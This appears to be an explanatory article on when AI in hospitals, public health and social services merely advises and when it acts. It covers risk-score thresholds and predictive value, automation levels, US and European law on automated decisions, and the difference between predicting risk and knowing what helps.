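# When AI should advise and when it should act in public health and social services

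## How AI enters decisions in health and social services

Hospitals, public health programmes, benefit agencies and child protection services make large numbers of decisions about people, such as whom to examine first, who qualifies for help at home and which family gets a visit. Many of these decisions now involve artificial intelligence (AI). Predictive AI uses a statistical model to estimate from past records how likely something is for a given person. Generative AI uses a language model to transcribe a conversation, summarise a file or draft a letter. Either kind can serve in an advisory role, where nothing happens to the person until a human decides, or in an intervening role, where the output takes effect unless a human stops or reverses it.

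In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported predictive AI in their electronic health records, according to ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department. In England, the Local Government Association surveyed councils in late 2025, and 110 of 151 responded. Mondaq's *Children's Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing* reports that 79% of respondents used AI in children's services, while 4% had an AI strategy for those services. The OECD still describes AI in public services as experimental, and finds that governments introduce it much faster than they evaluate it. AI can be both widespread and experimental because many organisations use a tool somewhere but few have rebuilt a service around one.

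### One case from referral to complaint

In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old woman goes home from hospital after a fall, and her daughter asks the council for help. The council has to gather information, estimate what is likely to happen to the mother, choose an action, carry it out, and answer the family if they object. Software can be used at each of these steps.

When a social worker visits the mother and writes up their conversation, the AI tools used are mostly generative. In November 2026 the two ministries responsible for social care in England issued guidance on AI. According to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026), the uses they list include transcribing and summarising case notes, translating, and searching complex case histories. The ministries also cite a pilot in Swindon, where the average assessment conversation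 fell from 90 minutes to 30 and the write-up from four hours to an hour and a half. These are the government's own figures, and they don't measure whether a social worker finds out as much about an 82-year-old in 30 minutes as in 90.

Every later step depends on this record, which can be flawed before any model uses it. Mondaq reports that in the council survey, 71% of authorities received safeguarding information from outside partners as email attachments, and 60% said that missing or inconsistently used identifiers, such as a health service number, were an obstacle to sharing data.

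The council may next want to know how likely the mother is to fall again, or to need a care home within the year. A predictive model can estimate this from her age, diagnoses and past admissions. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, lists predictive analytics as a use of AI in social services, and gives the example of identifying children who may need additional help.

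Someone then chooses an action, such as a daily visit from a carer, an alarm to wear round the neck, a place on a waiting list, or no action at all. *Three Ways Artificial Intelligence Can Be Used*, a 2026 guide from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, describes software that drafts an initial assessment from several sources of data. CELCIS says a qualified practitioner must check the reasoning, look for what the tool has missed and take responsibility for the result.

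AI is newest at the step of carrying out the decision. CELCIS mentions health care pilots in which a single referral sets off appointments in several departments, transport and reminders, without a human approving each one. It calls such systems agents and considers them uncommon in public services so far. But much simpler software already carries out decisions. A contact centre's routing system, which CELCIS classes with the drafting tools, ranks the daughter's enquiry by urgency and sends it to a team. If the system ranks it low, the mother waits, even if no one at the council thinks of the ranking as a decision.

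If the council refuses support, the family can complain to it, and then go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman if they are not satisfied with the answer. The Ombudsman's *Introducing the new virtual assistant* announces a chatbot that explains how to complain and what the office can look at. The Ombudsman also plans to use AI for administrative work in investigations, and promises that a person will make every decision on a complaint.

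AI has no single role in "the council's decision." The same case can pass through a transcription tool that only informs, a queue that acts, and a reviewer who uses no software.

### The ward, the programme and the agency

Hospital patients consent to treatment, often just by holding out an arm, but rarely to the AI scoring behind it. They can refuse a drug or ask for another doctor, but a formal complaint comes after the event, and events on a ward move quickly. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Correct alerts came a median of 2 to 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the hospital system. A mistake can cause harm within a shift, though staff at the bedside have some chance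 of noticing it.

A public health programme makes decisions about a population, such as whom to invite to screening or which district gets the mobile clinic. Usually no individual has asked for the service. The OECD cites research suggesting that people accept AI more easily in services that go to everyone unrequested, because such services feel more abstract. Someone whom a model leaves off an invitation list will probably never find out, and so has no decision to appeal. The harm to each person is often small or gradual, and appears, if at all, in statistics months or years later.

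Welfare and child protection agencies also deal with people one at a time, but a claimant who needs the money can hardly be said to consent freely to the agency's methods, and a family under investigation did not apply for anything. The OECD reports that people generally want a choice about whether AI has a part in decisions on services they request for themselves. Formal appeals matter most in welfare and child protection, though they are slow and the people they are meant to protect have to file them. If the agency wrongly refuses a claimant, she may struggle to pay her rent, but the agency may learn of its mistake only if she appeals. If a wrong judgement leaves a child in danger, the agency may not find out until the child is injured.

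### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a person to indicate how likely an outcome is. For example, the sepsis alert that Wong and colleagues studied gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells the alert, and 731 hospitals used the current version in August 2025.

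The hospital picks a threshold for the score, and when a patient's score rises above it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. The system can flag someone who does not have the condition (a false positive) or fail to flag someone who does (a false negative).

Two measures describe how often a test avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. For a given test, moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with data on 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The test was PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland, and the biopsy showed which men had a significant cancer.

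| Threshold for a positive result (ng/mL/cc) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 3% |
| 0.08 | 98% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 72% | 57% |

At the lowest threshold, the test catches nearly every cancer but would also send almost every healthy man in the group for a biopsy. At the highest, it spares more than half of the healthy men a biopsy but misses 28% of the cancers. Statistics alone cannot determine which threshold to use. Monaghan and colleagues write that whoever sets it has to weigh the consequences of each kind of error, which means judging how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy.

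### Ten thousand patients

When an alert appears, a clinician most wants to know whether the patient is ill, which she can't tell from either measure. The relevant measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition. PPV depends on how common the condition is, and it can be surprisingly low even for a test that scores well on the other two measures.

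If 2% of 10,000 patients have a condition, 200 are ill and 9,800 are well. A system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 160 of the ill patients and miss 40. It would correctly leave 8,820 of the well patients unflagged and wrongly flag 980.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

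The system flags 1,140 people and 160 of them are ill, so the PPV is 160 / 1,140, or 14%. Six of every seven flags are false. The general formula gives the same result:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This result depends mostly on prevalence, the share of the population with the condition. If 20% of the patients were ill instead of 2%, the same system would have a PPV of 67%. Germany's public health institute published a starker example for rapid COVID-19 tests with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. With 5 infected people in 10,000, only 2% of positive results were correct, compared with 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 were infected. A programme that tests everyone can therefore have a much lower PPV than a clinic that uses the same test on people with symptoms.

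The German figures appear in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026), which also reports a study relevant to whether the people who receive flags can interpret them. In the study, 30 physicians and 56 students worked through eight problems like the one above. Between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined accuracy with confidence. Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones. The sample was small, and the problems used percentages, which people find harder than counts of patients, but decades of earlier research also suggests that doctors tend to overestimate what a positive result means.

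The 14% is also realistic. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the Epic sepsis alert silently over 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, and reported the results in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. With each stay counted once and a threshold of 25, the alert had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When they judged every prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse with a pager experiences, the PPV fell to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

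That study used the factory version of the model, and tuning it to local patients would probably help. Wong and colleagues tested locally tuned versions in four American hospital systems, over 227,091 encounters, and found PPVs between 13% and 26% at thresholds set to catch 60% of cases. The threshold that achieved this was 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a hospital cannot just copy its neighbour's setting. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce interruptions for staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model became hardly better than chance at predicting who would develop sepsis, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

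### The person who receives the flag

In most of these systems the flag goes to someone with the discretion to judge each case on its particulars. A nurse may know that a patient's heart rate is up because he has just walked back from the bathroom. A social worker may know that a client's three missed appointments were all on days when bus drivers were on strike.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public service workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers and social workers. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of the book's anniversary edition, Lipsky saw them working with huge caseloads, ambiguous goals and too few resources. He argued that the policy the public experiences consists of what these workers do. For example, a statute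 may promise help to families in need, but a caseworker with forty files decides which families count as in need that week.

Lipsky's account suggests that human judgement can cause problems as well as prevent them. A nurse who is free to dismiss false alarms may also dismiss a true one when exhausted, and two caseworkers can treat the same family differently. Automating these decisions still leaves some human judgement in the process, because someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts.

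If the 1,140 flags are advice, the 980 false ones take up about 82 hours of a clinician's time, assuming five minutes each, and the 160 ill patients get treatment only if she is still taking the alerts seriously when theirs arrive. If the system treats everyone it flags, the 160 get treatment at once, but 980 people get treatment they do not need. That might be acceptable for an extra blood test, but probably not for a strong drug. If the flag marks suspected benefit fraud and the automatic action stops a payment, 980 households lose income they were entitled to. The 40 people whom the system missed get no flag under either arrangement. The model, its threshold and its accuracy are the same in every case, so they do not determine who or what should turn a flag into an action.

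## What makes a system an adviser or an actor

Suppose hospitals A and B buy the same sepsis alert and choose the same threshold. When a score crosses the threshold at hospital A, a banner appears on the patient's chart, and nothing else happens until a doctor orders a blood test. At hospital B, the software orders the test, and a nurse draws the blood unless a doctor cancels the order. The alert advises at A and acts at B, although the same patient would get the same score at either hospital.

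Whether a system is an adviser or an actor depends on the default, which is what happens to a case if no human does anything. The default is no blood test at A and a blood test at B. The role therefore depends on the whole arrangement, including the software's settings, the staff on duty, the rules they follow and the time they have. If a benefit agency abolishes the post of the officer who read the system's recommendations and sends the recommendations straight to the payments team, it turns an adviser into an actor without changing the code.

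### Four functions and ten levels

Engineers worked on this problem in aircraft and control rooms long before hospitals had much software. The FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a machine's independent performance of a function that a human used to carry out. One job usually contains several functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four that a designer can automate:

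- **Information acquisition** is collecting the data, such as pulse readings or a claimant's payslips.
- **Information analysis** is working out what the data mean, for example by calculating a risk score.
- **Decision selection** is choosing what to do.
- **Action implementation** is doing it, by placing the order or stopping the payment.

They combined these functions with a ten-level scale that Sheridan had devised with William Verplank in the 1970s.

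| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own rules call for it |
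| 10 | Acts and ignores the human |

The boundary between the advisory and intervening roles falls between levels 5 and 6. If a human does not respond, a level 6 system goes ahead with the action, while a level 5 system does not.

A system can be automated to a different degree for each function. The alert at hospital A reads the record and calculates a score without anyone's approval, so its acquisition and analysis of information are almost fully automatic, but it plays no part in carrying out treatment. Describing such a system as "highly automated" is accurate but gives little information about its role.

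Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation mainly by how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of error. They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A doctor who vetoes orders has a different job from one who writes them, and may do that job less well.

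Critics object that a single scale assumes more automation must mean less human control, when a good design can provide plenty of both. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he and his colleagues expected. The scale has another gap for health and social services, because it covers only the computer and its operator and leaves out the patient or claimant.

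### Four tests

A system is an adviser if a case stays the same until a person responds, and an actor if the system can change the case without a response. One way to apply this test is to imagine that every reviewer is off sick for a week and count the cases that would still change. At hospital A the alert would have changed none, and at hospital B it would have led to a blood test for every patient it flagged. The test doesn't show which arrangement is safer, because a patient with sepsis goes untreated if nobody reads the alert at hospital A.

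The power to stop an action is useful only if someone has time to use it. Suppose a system places 60 orders overnight, all of which take effect at 10 a.m., and one doctor starts reviewing them at 8 a.m. If each takes her three minutes, she can review at most 40 before the deadline, so at least 20 will take effect unread.

**Can the step be undone?** It matters whether anyone can reverse the step's consequences, and who bears them in the meantime. An agency can restart a payment in a day, but that does not give a tenant back the flat she has already lost. A blood draw cannot be undone, but that hardly matters.

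The same advice can be riskier when it goes directly to the affected person than when it goes to a professional. A doctor, nurse or caseworker has a chance to catch a mistake before it reaches that person. An app that tells a diabetic man how much insulin to inject is an adviser, because he decides whether to follow it. But he may have no way to check the dose, and a wrong one can put him in hospital within hours.

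### Hard cases

The tests give mixed answers for many ordinary arrangements.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Time to object | Can it be undone? | Does the person meet the output directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked waiting list | Staff offer places in the listed order | Until the places are full | The rank can, the lost weeks can't | No, only the wait |
| Order placed unless a doctor cancels | The order goes ahead | The cancellation window | Depends on the order | Usually through a nurse |
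| Drafted letter, sent after one click | The letter stays in the queue | Until the click | Not once it arrives | Yes, word for word |
| Score above which a supervisor must justify inaction | Depends on the rule | Until the rule's deadline | An investigation can end, but the family has been through it | No, an investigator comes |

Whether a system that ranks a waiting list is advising or acting depends on how staff use the ranking. Suppose 300 people are waiting for 12 places. If a clerk works down from the top, the ranking allocates the places, so the system is acting. The woman ranked 290th has in practice been refused, although nobody decided to refuse her. If a panel reads the files and treats the rank as one consideration among several, the system is advising.

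The order that goes ahead unless a doctor cancels it is level 6 on the scale. If the software filled in the same order but waited for a signature, it would be level 5. A hospital may be able to move from level 5 to level 6 by changing one setting, perhaps to save doctors some clicks, and people there may not think of this as giving the software a new power.

An AI-drafted letter is formally advice if it isn't sent until an official approves it. But an official who must clear 100 letters an hour has 36 seconds for each. If she also can't open the file or edit the text, her approval is nominal review, which is sign-off without the time, information or authority to change outcomes. Such a letter is more accurately counted as automated and judged by its effects, such as the deadline that a debt notice starts on the day it arrives.

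Whether the score advises or acts depends on how the agency wrote the rule. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a threshold of this kind to screen reports of child neglect and abuse. If an investigation opens unless the supervisor writes a justification, the score has an intervening role. If the case waits for her signature either way, the role is advisory, but disagreeing is still harder than agreeing. She can agree with a click, but to disagree she has to write and sign a paragraph that someone will find if the child later comes to harm.

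### Recommending and confirming

A system can recommend something before a human decides, or it can make a decision that takes effect only if a human confirms it. Both are advisory by the default test, since nothing happens without the human, but making a decision with a recommendation in hand is a different task from confirming one already made.

A social worker who has a family's file, a risk score and three possible services still has to choose a service and needs reasons for her choice. If the screen shows "Refer to parenting programme" above a "Confirm" button, the system has already selected a service, and she only has to decide whether to object. She can then confirm the referral because she has no objection, without having a reason for it. She may not even consider the other two services, because nothing on the screen prompts her to.

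The timing of the output also matters. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer can notice if the two differ, but if she sees the answer first, she has no independent view to compare it with unless she deliberately forms one. An organisation that wants independent opinions from its staff has to arrange the work so that they form their own view before they see the output.

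### American law: can the clinician check the advice?

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the oversight of devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on its reading of the law, sets out four criteria. Software must meet all four to escape:

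1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
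4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient.

The first two criteria classify software by the data it uses. For instance, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses the stream is a device. The other two criteria are more relevant to whether a system is an adviser or an actor. The third requires the user to be a professional, so software that advises patients or their carers counts as a device.

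The FDA considers time pressure under its fourth criterion, reasoning that a professional with a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also expects urgency to increase automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, though it cites only a 2004 conference paper for this. The FDA therefore treats an alarm that notifies a doctor of possible sepsis as a device, even if the doctor does everything that follows. So the American rule divides advisory systems into those whose advice a clinician can check and those whose advice she probably can't.

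Two of the FDA's examples show that similar programs can be regulated differently because of the information they give the doctor. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not regulated as a device because the doctor gets the full study reports and can see which studies best match her patient. The depression program provides neither, so it is regulated as a device.

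In January 2026 the FDA changed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 2022 guidance required a list of options. This gave a developer whose program found one suitable antibiotic a reason to list others as well. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that risk scores are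 also no longer strictly excluded.

The guidance pairs software that gets this leniency with close relatives that do not:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA continues to oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
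| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

In each pair, the clinician has time to think in the left-hand case and little or none in the right-hand one. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still weighs it under the fourth. The change therefore helps developers of non-urgent, single-answer tools but does little for developers of alarms.

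According to the National Law Review, the FDA's new policy does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. Doctors would often want to question that judgment, and the manufacturer will presumably be the first to make it. Some of the FDA's examples fit the idea badly, such as a one-year risk of death, which is a number rather than an option. The agency also made the change without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size.

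All four criteria concern what the software is intended for. A manufacturer can write that a professional should review, revise and finalise every output, but a busy clinic can still accept them all with little review.

### European law: when the score is the decision

European data protection law applies to benefit offices and banks as well as hospitals, and it regulates the decision rather than the product. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Tighter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. The regulation's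 preamble adds that such a measure should not concern a child.

The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having software produce a score and a person sign the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose what information it had used and how it had weighted it. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

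The CJEU read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's processing was automated. To assess the effect on the person, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on that score.

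Its main supporting argument was that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe her one, but would generally be unable to give it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, mentions local government among the fields where automated decisions are now established. Suppose a council in an EU country buys a care-needs score from a company, and its officers refuse home help to nearly everyone who scores below 30. On the CJEU's reasoning, the score could be the decision, even though an officer signed each refusal. The council would then need one of the three exceptions, most likely a law that authorises the practice. It remains unclear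 how much reliance on a score counts as strong, because the Court set no percentage. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies where one agency both produces the score and makes the decision. The Court's argument about the gap in protection relied on these being separate organisations, so it has less force where a single agency can explain the score itself.

The CJEU judgment and the default test can classify the same score differently. Under the default test, the score is advice because nothing happens to an applicant until the officer refuses her. The CJEU looked at what people did with the score across many cases, and by that measure it can be an action. The default shows how an organisation set up a system, but checking how the system works in practice requires looking at the pattern of outcomes. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

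### The United Kingdom's change of 2025

The UK kept Article 22 after it left the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

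The old approach still applies to sensitive data, a large exception in health and social care. If a significant decision uses health data even in part, an organisation may fully automate it only with the person's explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and either a law or a contract calls for the decision. An agency that assesses a housing claim from rent and income can therefore automate far more freely than one that assesses a disability claim from medical reports. The legal charity Public Law Project objected to this division before the bill passed. Its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* argued that, for every decision outside the sensitive categories, people would lose their existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

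The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers may specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as meaningful involvement. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, which discusses employers, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An official who clicks "send" on a letter that she can't alter would fail that standard. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

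In the same section, Parliament set a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. Suppose a benefit payment stops unless an official steps in within a day, and no official looks at the case. This would almost certainly be an automated decision under the test for benefit agencies, but not under the intelligence services' test, because an official could have stepped in.

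## Knowing who is at risk and knowing what helps

A council's model may accurately estimate an elderly woman's risk of falling again but contain no information about whether a weekly exercise class would reduce that risk. The council needs some reason to think the class would help her, whether a social worker follows the model's advice or software books the class automatically.

### Risk and effect

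Statisticians write risk as P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y, such as a fall within a year, for people with characteristics X, such as their age and past admissions. To define an effect, they imagine two versions of the same person's year. Y(1) is her outcome if she attends the class and Y(0) is her outcome if she doesn't, with 1 for a fall and 0 for no fall. The average effect of the class on people with characteristics X is then:

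E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

Because Y is a fall, the effect is negative when the class helps. Suppose a council has 100 places and can offer them to any of three groups of 100 people (the numbers are invented):

| Group | People who fall without the class | People who fall with it | Average effect | People spared a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very frail | 60 | 57 | −0.03 | 3 |
| Unsteady since a hospital stay | 40 | 25 | −0.15 | 15 |
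| Fit | 10 | 9 | −0.01 | 1 |

The council spares 15 people a fall if it gives the places in the class to those who are unsteady after a hospital stay, but only 3 if it gives them to those at highest risk. Choosing by risk would therefore put the wrong people in the class even if the risk estimates were perfect. The best group also depends on what the council offers. Padded underwear that protects the hips might help the very frail most, even though their risk of falling has not changed.

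The council can check a prediction by waiting a year and counting falls. That count alone doesn't show the effect of attending, because nobody can observe both what happens to a person if she attends and what happens if she doesn't. The usual solution is a randomised trial, which assigns places by chance so that the people with and without one are otherwise similar on average.

Old records can also mislead because they contain the effects of past treatment. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care more often, and the better care had reduced their risk. A manager who used the score to decide who could do without intensive care would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

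### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions do need only a prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a policymaker who is considering a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and is considering an umbrella. The rain dance is worthwhile only if it causes rain. The umbrella has no effect on the weather, so its owner only has to know how likely rain is. They express the difference in an equation, where X₀ is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff:

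dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the direct value of the action, which depends on Y, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The product after it is the value the action has because it changes Y, and calculating that requires knowledge of cause and effect. The product is zero for an umbrella, and the direct value is zero for a rain dance. Most medical treatments are like the rain dance, because patients accept them only in the hope of changing the outcome.

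Their health example is an exception. A hip or knee replacement costs about $15,000 and brings months of pain, and the benefit comes later, so the operation is futile for someone who dies within the year. Whether it will be futile is mainly a question of prediction, because the operation isn't meant to postpone death. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model from insurance claims for 65,395 older Americans who had the operation in 2010 and tested it on another 32,695. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused. Over the following 11 months, 4.2% of all the patients died, compared with 24.2% of the tenth the model rated riskiest.

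A simulation reassigned operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients of average risk. Across Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, this would have avoided 10,512 futile operations and redirected $158 million a year, but it would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

Wang and colleagues object to that ratio of nearly four postponements for each futile operation avoided, and to the simulation's assumption that everyone with the same risk of death benefits equally. Some patients recover more slowly than others or are more willing to take a chance. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly checked this assumption by looking at physiotherapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain, which should all indicate who stands to gain. None varied significantly with predicted risk. This is some evidence that the riskiest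 patients would gain about as much as the others if they lived, but it can't account for what each patient wants. A man with a 24% chance of dying within the year might still choose surgery for the prospect of walking to the shops. He can weigh that risk if his surgeon tells him about it, but not if software uses it to move him down the list.

### The case against deciding by prediction

Kleinberg and colleagues also listed detention before trial as a prediction problem, because a judge has to estimate whether a defendant will commit a crime if released. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that even this decision is an intervention. A judge can also choose the conditions of release, and a score based on fixed facts such as age and criminal record gives little idea which conditions would lower the risk. Similarly, even a perfect prediction of who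 will miss court may not show how to help them attend. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed appearances.

Treating a strong predictor of a bad outcome may do nothing to prevent that outcome. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example in which intensive policing leads to both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, but therapy to reduce resentment wouldn't change the policing or the arrests. Similarly, missed antenatal appointments might predict a difficult birth, but if both result from living far from a clinic, a letter about attendance won't make the birth safer. Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to identify possible causes and then testing interventions in experiments. According to a survey they cite, only 16% of evaluations of American criminal justice interventions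 used randomised experiments.

Wang and colleagues extend the criticism well beyond courts. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, examined eight of them closely, and argue that the same seven flaws affect them all. One flaw is that predicting a risk doesn't show what would reduce it. A university may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't keep her if she is leaving to move to another city. A family may get a high score for child maltreatment because of poverty or because of abuse, and the score doesn't show which, though money might relieve poverty and would do little about abuse.

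Models also often predict a stand-in for the outcome that matters. ImpactPro, which health systems use to choose patients for extra care, predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much she needed. Cost underestimates the needs of ill patients who can't get to a doctor, because little is spent on them.

In a 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" and wanted developers to have to show that they are not harmful. In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they argue instead that these systems fail to achieve what their developers promise. Their alternatives include simple categories and lotteries among people who qualify. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers and the oldest people instead of ranking individuals by their predicted risk of death. People could estimate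 when their turn would come and argue in public about the order.

Wang and colleagues disagree with Kleinberg and colleagues partly about how high to set the standard. Wang and colleagues report finding no problem where someone could identify the *best* intervention without causal modelling. But an intervention can be worthwhile without being the best one, just as an umbrella can be worth carrying even if a taxi would have been better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), co-written by two of the economists behind the umbrella example, estimates the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. It finds that every one was a "free lunch", with benefits to society at no net cost to the government. Even so, the paper recommends more development and careful evaluation, and does not take the figures to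 mean that governments should necessarily expand these systems. The two sides are fairly close on the need to test what happens after a prediction.

### Choosing which mothers to call

The Indian charity ARMMAN has run several field studies to test what happens after a prediction. It runs a free service that sends pregnant women and new mothers recorded voice messages, one or two minutes long, about their own health and their baby's. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. A phone call from a health worker may bring a woman back, but there are far more women than health workers can call.

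ARMMAN's research partners first predicted which women would stop listening. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) notes that models of this kind often flag more people than staff can reach. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe the replacement. The name of the method comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a long row of them and can pull only a few levers each round, and the machines are "restless" because they change even when nobody touches them. Here each woman is a machine and each call is a pull. The system repeats these steps every week:

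1. It classes a woman as engaging if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and otherwise as not engaging.
2. It estimates how likely she is to be engaging next week with a call and without one. No woman has had enough calls to provide these figures herself, so the researchers sorted past participants into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns. The system matches each new woman to a cluster by characteristics such as age, education and income.
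3. It converts the estimates into a priority score called the Whittle index. Imagine that someone offers the planner a reward for leaving this woman alone this week. The index is the smallest reward at which the planner no longer minds whether she gets a call.
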